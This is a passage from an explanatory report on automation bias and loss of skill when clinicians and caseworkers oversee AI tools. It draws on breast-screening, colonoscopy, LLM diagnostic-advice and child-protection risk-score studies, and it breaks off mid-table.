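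Less experienced readers may also have the most to gain when the software is right. Pesapane cites a July 2026 study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Withholding the software from inexperienced readers would protect them from its mistakes but also deprive them of this help.

### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared two ways of running a whole screening service. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026).

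In the AI-supported group that Conti and colleagues describe, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first looked at each scan without the marks.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
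| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found about 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They are the best available check on omission errors in the trial, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed may later appear as an interval cancer.

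The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a news release from Lund University, which ran the trial, announces "fewer missed cancer cases" on this basis. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the trial's estimate is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it passed narrowly.

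The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from the drop in interval cancers. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. Finding such cancers, known as overdiagnosis, can make screening look more sensitive while exposing women to unnecessary treatment. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes, so finding many of them early may well have helped. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

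MASAI also did not measure how often radiologists followed a wrong score or overlooked a cancer because the system had not marked it. It shows that any such errors did not outweigh the system's benefits on the outcomes it measured.

### The German study

The German PRAIM study gives more detail on how radiologists responded to the software. Eisemann and colleagues analysed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal and left scans it could not classify confidently untagged. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious scans. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, an alert showed where the possible cancer was, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

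After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled about the same share of women either way.

The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it for scans with a normal tag and switched to other software for the rest. In the raw figures, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, and recalls were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. The researchers checked their adjusted results in several ways and got similar answers, but this is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

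Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, a little under half. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, which Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right, because the women need two to three years of follow-up.

The normal tags allow a rough test for omission errors, because the software also classified the scans in the control group, where the radiologists used other software and did not see its classifications.

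| Scans that the software classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Went to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Led to a recall | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists sent these scans to a consensus conference at least as often with the tag as without it, which suggests that the tag did not make them stop looking. But they found cancer less often with the tag, which could mean that it led them to miss some. This is weak evidence at most, because there were only 45 cancers in total and radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. Many scans in the AI group also had one reader who did not use the AI.

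Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with a normal tag and 30 seconds on scans with no verdict. Reading an easy scan faster is sensible, but it leaves less time to notice a cancer the software has missed. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias may even be useful here, because a normal tag can discourage unnecessary recalls. Deferring to the software helps a healthy woman who would otherwise face more tests, but it could harm a woman whose cancer has been tagged as normal.

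Eisemann and colleagues simulated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women in the AI group despite a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Reviewing these scans did more harm than good if every mistake counts equally, but missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman, so a health service might reasonably decide that finding those 20 cancers was worth the extra tests.

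### How readers can be misled while screening improves

The results are consistent because planted-error studies mainly measure what people do when the software is wrong, while programme studies also count all the cases where it is right.

Suppose radiologists find 70% of cancers without AI, 85% of the cancers that AI marks and only 39% of those it leaves unmarked. The 39% figure comes from Taib and colleagues, and the other two are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 cancers, the radiologists would find 700 without AI. They would find 804 if AI left 100 unmarked, but only 666 if it left 400 unmarked. In this example, AI improves overall detection as long as it leaves fewer than about a third of the cancers unmarked, even though radiologists are much more likely to miss a cancer when AI fails to mark it.

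Taib and colleagues chose a set in which the software missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. Of the 1,202 cancers that radiologists found in PRAIM's control group, the software had classed only 25, or about 2%, as normal. The true share must be higher, because that count leaves out cancers that the radiologists also missed. The comparison is also inexact because a normal tag differs from a missing mark. Even so, false reassurance seems to have been much rarer in the German programme than in the experiment.

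The workflow can catch some of the remaining mistakes. In MASAI, radiologists looked at each scan before they saw any marks, so they could form their own view. In PRAIM, the safety-net alert appeared only after the radiologist had called the scan clear. Doctors can also reject a false alarm at the consensus conference before they recall a woman.

These protections are weaker against omission errors, because a scan that nobody finds suspicious never reaches a consensus conference. In PRAIM, a second radiologist who had not seen the tag could still catch a cancer that the first one missed. In MASAI, only one radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or below, so no second reader could catch a missed cancer. The interval-cancer results suggest that this did not cause a large increase in missed cancers, but they cannot rule out a small one.

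According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI-assisted reading in Denmark found one more cancer per 1,000 women, with about a fifth fewer recalls and a third less reading work. But a system's errors may still become more common when clinics change their equipment or software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's system at 12 NHS sites that did not affect patients' care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier test data that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the system called a scan suspicious.

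Experienced radiologists might not notice such a change. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that people used to good results may overlook a decline after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommends that each clinic regularly test its AI on a separate set of scans representative of its own patients.

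## Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

The breast-screening studies measured how well radiologists read scans with the help of software. Researchers in colonoscopy have also studied deskilling, by measuring how well doctors work without the software once they are used to it. Deskilling matters for human oversight because someone who cannot judge a case unaided will find it hard to notice when the software is wrong.

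In 2025, researchers reported that experienced Polish doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of their unaided colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI. The study cannot show that AI caused the decline, and studies in Norway and Japan did not find one.

### How doctors and software find polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The doctor looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas helps prevent bowel cancer, but doctors miss 20% to 26% of them in routine practice, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*.

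Nobody can count the adenomas a doctor missed in an ordinary examination. Health services therefore use the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. If two doctors see similar patients and one has a much lower rate, that doctor is probably missing more. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy.

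The adenoma detection rate is still a crude measure, because a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three gets the same credit as one who finds all four. The rate also depends heavily on who the patients are. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones.

Detection software analyses the video as it comes in and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one. Speed matters because a polyp may be recognisable in only a few frames. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes a German system, trained on more than 506,000 hand-labelled images, that takes a median of 130 milliseconds to mark a polyp.

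In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Results from routine practice have been less consistent, and no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in November and December 2021. Because the centres were in a larger trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with unaided ones from the three months after.

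The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

| Unaided colonoscopies | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
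| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

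The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. These are larger or more abnormal than other adenomas and more likely to become cancer. The fall in detection therefore seems to be mainly in less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a modest change.

### Being misled and losing the skill

Automation bias can make a doctor overlook a visible polyp because the software hasn't drawn a box around it. In an unaided colonoscopy the software gives no advice, so bad advice on that patient cannot explain a worse result. If the software is responsible, it must have changed how the doctor works in general.

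Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in a published letter about the Polish study. They prefer to call the longer-term change "skill reallocation", because a doctor who puts less effort into spotting polyps may put more into exposing the whole lining or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

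That is reasonable in general, since nobody wants doctors to practise every task a machine does well. But Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and did not measure performance on most of the tasks that might have improved in exchange.

The two effects can also reinforce each other. A doctor who has become worse at finding polyps unaided will probably catch fewer of those the software misses, even if they remain suspicious of it.

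The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial process control. Designers automate the work they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which people keep by practising, but automation removes most chances to practise. An experienced operator who has only watched for several years may be out of practice when the alarm sounds. The situation is also likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before.

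Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on what they learned from running it by hand, but their successors never had that experience. A very reliable system may therefore need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely practise running it by hand.

Her argument fits the Polish doctors less well than it first appears. After the software arrived, they did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the study period without it, so they had plenty of unaided practice. Three months also seems a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose skill at finding polyps.

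A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to relying on AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used detection software. If doctors carry that habit into unaided procedures, they could miss more polyps even though they still have the skill to find them.

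### Did the software cause the fall?

In the larger trial, the software was on some days and off on others, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or avoid it altogether. The comparison between the two periods is therefore a before-and-after one, and anything else that changed that winter could have affected it.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 after it was introduced. These patients partly replaced the screening patients, so the doctors may not have been busier overall. But people from further down a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

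The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients into two groups at age 60, which is a rough correction when age matters so much. They did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. They describe the reasons as broadly similar in the two periods, but the difference was significant in their own statistical test.

Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate in colonoscopies done with the software was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same group of doctors achieved before they had it. Deskilling could explain this if the software made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost. But both the aided and unaided rates would also fall if the new patients had fewer adenomas.

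Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude from these figures that if AI makes doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy, randomised trials that compare aided with unaided procedures by the same doctors will exaggerate AI's benefit. In Poland, the software appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the whole gain could have been a partial recovery from a loss that the software had caused.

The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the drop among the men could easily be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at centres where they had started high, and the researchers acknowledge that some of this may be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

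Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skill is unlikely to have changed for other reasons, because experienced doctors do not change much in a few months. But the same reasoning counts against the idea that AI eroded their skill in that time.

A comparison with similar centres without the software would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Dominitz and colleagues made such a comparison in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose by 4 percentage points at sites with the software and fell slightly at sites without it. Rates can evidently fall without exposure to AI, although the fall at these sites was much smaller than six points.

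In their reply to van de Sande and other correspondents, three of the Polish study's authors describe it as a way of generating hypotheses and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They also point to research in aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues reported the main contrary result from 2026 in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Mori is also an author of the Polish study. The team followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

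| Share with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

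The Norwegian study was also less likely to detect the kind of loss reported in Poland. It did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, and people who gain little from an aid may not come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors reached the last phase an average of almost two years after they began, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

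The estimate for the experienced doctors is also imprecise. Its confidence interval includes both a fall in their rate to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The study found no deskilling, but its results do not rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the Polish study in an important respect, because its doctors worked both with and without the software from 2021 to 2023. Their hospital, in Japan, had installed it in half of its examination rooms. The researchers compared 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates did not change significantly. If alternating between aided and unaided work reliably caused deskilling, it should have appeared in that time.

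The editorial on the study, titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but points out that it comes from one hospital and that the software's developers were on the research team. It also says the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in that study were experienced. Patients in the Japanese study were not randomly assigned either. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers attribute this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. They also say that studies of deskilling differ too much in their methods to support a firm conclusion.

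Even less evidence supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with the software did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. This result goes against that worry, but the study included only six doctors.

The Polish result is a good reason to investigate deskilling but not strong evidence that it happens. The Japanese and Norwegian results are some evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, at least when doctors continue to do some of their work unaided.

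### What would show the same loss among officials

An official who once assessed claims from the original documents may now spend the day checking software's recommendations or editing its drafts. The colonoscopy studies offer only indirect evidence about how this affects the official's judgement. Spotting a polyp on a moving image depends mostly on visual attention, while assessing a claim means finding the relevant facts, applying the law and weighing competing considerations.

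A convincing test would have to begin before the software arrived. An agency could have independent experts agree on the facts and the range of acceptable decisions for a set of closed files, then ask officials to assess those files from scratch. It could then introduce the software in randomly chosen teams and, six months or a year later, give everyone new, equally difficult files to assess unaided. If the teams with software had got worse relative to the others, deskilling would be the most likely explanation. A further test after a few weeks without the software could help distinguish a lost skill from a temporary habit of inattention.

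The agency would need to count unfounded objections as well as missed problems. A laboratory can confirm that a growth found during a colonoscopy is an adenoma, but an official who raises more objections to planning applications is not necessarily a better judge of them. The test should also follow the same people over time, because an office can lose a skill without any individual losing it if experienced staff leave and their replacements have never written an assessment unaided.

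Officials may also stop making exceptions because the new forms leave no room for them, as happened when the Netherlands computerised student grants. These officials have lost discretion, but they might still recognise a case that deserves an exception. Having them assess closed files outside the normal system would show whether they can.

Ordinary office records cannot distinguish between these possibilities, since the agreement rate may also rise because the software has improved. If an agency took no measurements before it adopted the software, a later test can show how well its officials work unaided, but not whether they used to be better.

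## Doctors who receive diagnoses from language models

A large language model, which learns to write from huge amounts of text, can give a doctor a diagnosis, the reasons for it and a list of further tests. Colonoscopy software, by contrast, draws a box and leaves the doctor to decide what is in it.

Experiments show that wrong advice from language models makes doctors' diagnoses worse. In Kenyan clinics where a language model checked clinicians' work on real patients, a more common problem seems to have been that clinicians ignored good advice.

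### Advice that comes with an argument

A risk score or a mark on a scan comes without reasons, so the doctor has to go back to the patient or the image to judge it. A language model also gives reasons. If a woman has chest pain after a long flight, the model might suggest a blood clot in the lung and cite the flight, her fast pulse and her low oxygen. This helps a doctor who had not thought of a clot. But the diagnosis can be wrong even if all those facts are true, and a doctor who has just read a good case for a clot may not ask about the fever that points to pneumonia.

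The doctor can also question the model, for example by asking what evidence there is against a clot. This may expose a mistake, but the reply comes from the same system and can also be fluent but wrong.

Fluent explanations probably make people defer more. Sánchez calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some of the explanations contained errors. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would need to give doctors the same wrong diagnosis with and without a well-written argument.

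Doctors do not always make good use of a language model's advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, fifty doctors worked through up to six written cases, and those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, doctors did improve with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

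### The trial in Pakistan

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how doctors respond to wrong advice from a language model. All 44 doctors in the study had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the doctors could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which runs on a model that OpenAI first released in May 2024. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using ChatGPT was optional, and all the doctors could use their normal reference sources. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted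 ChatGPT.

Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| Average over all six cases | Correct advice throughout | Wrong advice in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

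After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points, both far too large to put down to chance.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the second group's first choice was still right in about 62% of those cases, despite the wrong advice. But some doctors never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the averages suggest.

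No group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The trial therefore cannot show how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with no advice.

It also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone took it and doctors without the training might have done worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by the same team, tested a further safeguard with 72 AI-trained doctors. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which sponsored the trial, describes the safeguard as a reminder of the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The model was ChatGPT-5.1, from November 2025.

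### A second check in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the network's AI Consult tool, which used GPT-4o.

The tool runs in the background and responds only after the clinician has made a judgement. When the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves on, the software sends the record to GPT-4o, which returns a colour and a comment. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible serious problem and produces a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

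WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an infant with a heart murmur that the clinical officer said she would have missed on any other day. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in 15 clinics access to the tool. For the other half, the tool ran but showed them nothing. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors then reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

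| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These results cover March and April, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool. Diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49% (rates calculated from the published figures).

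The panel could judge only what clinicians had written down, and pairs of reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may come from better record-keeping. They also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 for clinicians without it.

Penda and OpenAI ran the study. OpenAI paid for it, helped analyse and report the results, and selected the doctors on the panel. Both organisations stood to gain from a good result, but hiding the groups from the panel removed one important way for that interest to affect the findings.

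### Clinicians who ignored the alerts

At first, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

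This ranking counts every override of a red alert as a failure, even when the override was justified. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections as red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything and couldn't keep medicine down. Pressure to clear alerts could create automation bias among clinicians who had previously shown little of it.

The colours were informative, but a green tick could also mislead clinicians who took it as proof that the treatment was right. Across both groups, the panel found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green result for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red one. Korom and colleagues did not measure how many clinicians took green as proof.

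A later randomised trial in Penda's clinics looked more closely at the alerts. It ran from April to July 2025, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), report the results. The model was again GPT-4o. (They describe it as the May 2025 release, although the trial began in April.)

Expert doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these must have involved advice the experts considered safe, so most of the unjustified responses were probably failures to take good advice. Some of these failures may be due to algorithm aversion and others to clinicians being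 busy.

### Whether patients did better

The main outcome in that trial was treatment failure, which Agweyu and colleagues counted if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

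After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment reversed the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

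Expert reviewers did give higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool, as in the earlier study. Unlike that study, the trial included no extra incentives to use the tool, which may have limited its effect.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a health organisation based in Seattle, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

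### Planted errors and everyday use

As with breast screening, the results from Pakistan and Kenya do not contradict each other, because Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the advice while Korom and colleagues measured the net effect of good and bad advice. The timing also differed, since AI Consult, the tool used in Kenya, commented on decisions clinicians had already entered.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers as the Kenyan trial, evaluated an earlier version of AI Consult and counted the wrong advice it gave in real use. Doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and judged the advice actively harmful in 115 of them, or 7.8%. More than half of those harmful recommendations, 67, appeared in the clinician's final notes. The tool helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their original notes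 in a larger number of cases, 118.

Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 cases from that version and found no unsafe advice. At a rate of 7.8%, it should have found about eight. The two sets of reviewers must have applied different standards, or the tool's advice changed between the reviews.

Tao and colleagues looked for deference in another way in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial of a chatbot that assessed patients before they saw a specialist. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's help from those of specialists who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could miss a few doctors accepting a few wrong assessments, because the notes as a whole would hardly change.

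### More accurate models and less visible errors

Doctors may catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes when the model is more accurate, so a modest improvement in the model could leave patients worse off. Suppose a model is wrong in 20% of cases and doctors correct 60% of its errors, leaving uncorrected errors in 8% of all cases. If a newer model is wrong in 12% of cases and doctors correct only 20% of its errors, the share of cases with uncorrected errors rises to 9.6%. If the newer model is wrong in only 5% of cases and doctors still correct 20% of its errors, that share falls to 4%.

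The most relevant study is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026). They built CORA, a system that finds passages in medical guidelines and textbooks and cites them to support its answer. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and chose a final answer.

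The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study's counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by always accepting its answer.

In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

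CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated its sources saw support for its answer, and on 66% of the others. Doctors therefore had good reason to trust answers that seemed supported, but they were also much worse at catching the errors among them. A generally more accurate model could cause the same problem.

However, the numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary the sources. Doctors also judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by it may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources. The study did not compare CORA with a version without citations.

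Some evidence also suggests that showing more of a model's work can help. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors assessed answers from OpenAI's o3 (released in April 2025) that showed how the model had used tools to reach them. They were less likely to trust wrong answers or distrust right ones than with a reasoning model that did not use tools in this way. But the study measured how doctors rated and ranked the answers, which may differ from what they would do with a patient.

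None of these studies compared how many errors similar doctors caught in an older and a newer model's diagnoses of the same cases. It is plausible that better models make the remaining errors harder to notice, but without such a comparison it is unproven. Correction rates measured with GPT-4o or Llama-4 Scout may not hold for the more capable models of 2026.

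## Child-protection staff who overrode wrong risk scores

In most of the experiments on doctors, researchers planted the errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child-protection staff wrong risk scores during their ordinary work. Researchers later compared how staff responded to wrong and correct scores.

Staff overrode many of the wrong scores, apparently without knowing that the software had a fault. They could probably do so because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves.

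### From the phone call to the investigation

When someone phones the county's hotline about a child, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations, such as physical or sexual abuse. Staff have discretion over the rest, which include neglect, truancy and drug use by parents. These discretionary reports make up about four-fifths of the total, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

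Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also shown call workers a score from 1 to 20. Its designers describe how it works in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). The software searches the county's records on the children and adults named in the report, including earlier child-welfare cases, jail and juvenile probation records, and mental health treatment. The first version also used records of welfare benefits.

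That version predicted how likely each child was to be placed in foster care or elsewhere outside the home within two years. It also predicted how likely the child was to be reported again in that time if the county did not investigate. The call worker saw only the highest score for any child in the family.

Neither prediction measures abuse directly, because removal depends on decisions by officials and courts, and a new report depends on someone deciding to make one. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that a child could get a high score for repeat reports because the parents were fighting over custody. They dropped the prediction of repeat reports from the second version, which replaced the first after November 2018.

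They also compared the second version's scores with hospital records. The odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children the tool rated high-risk as for other children. This ratio was 1.41 among black children and 1.89 among non-black children, so the score is related to harm, but less strongly for black children.

In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a call worker could decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

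### Wrong scores in live use

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the fault in the first version of the risk-scoring tool. Some of the tool's database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so it could score a family with a long child-welfare history as if it had none.

The researchers studied 11,802 reports in which staff were free to decide and the tool had enough information to show a score. They recalculated each score from the corrected records and compared it with the one the call worker had seen. Most of the original scores had been right or nearly right.

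| Reports | Share that staff chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| Score shown as 11 to 15, but too low | almost 60% |
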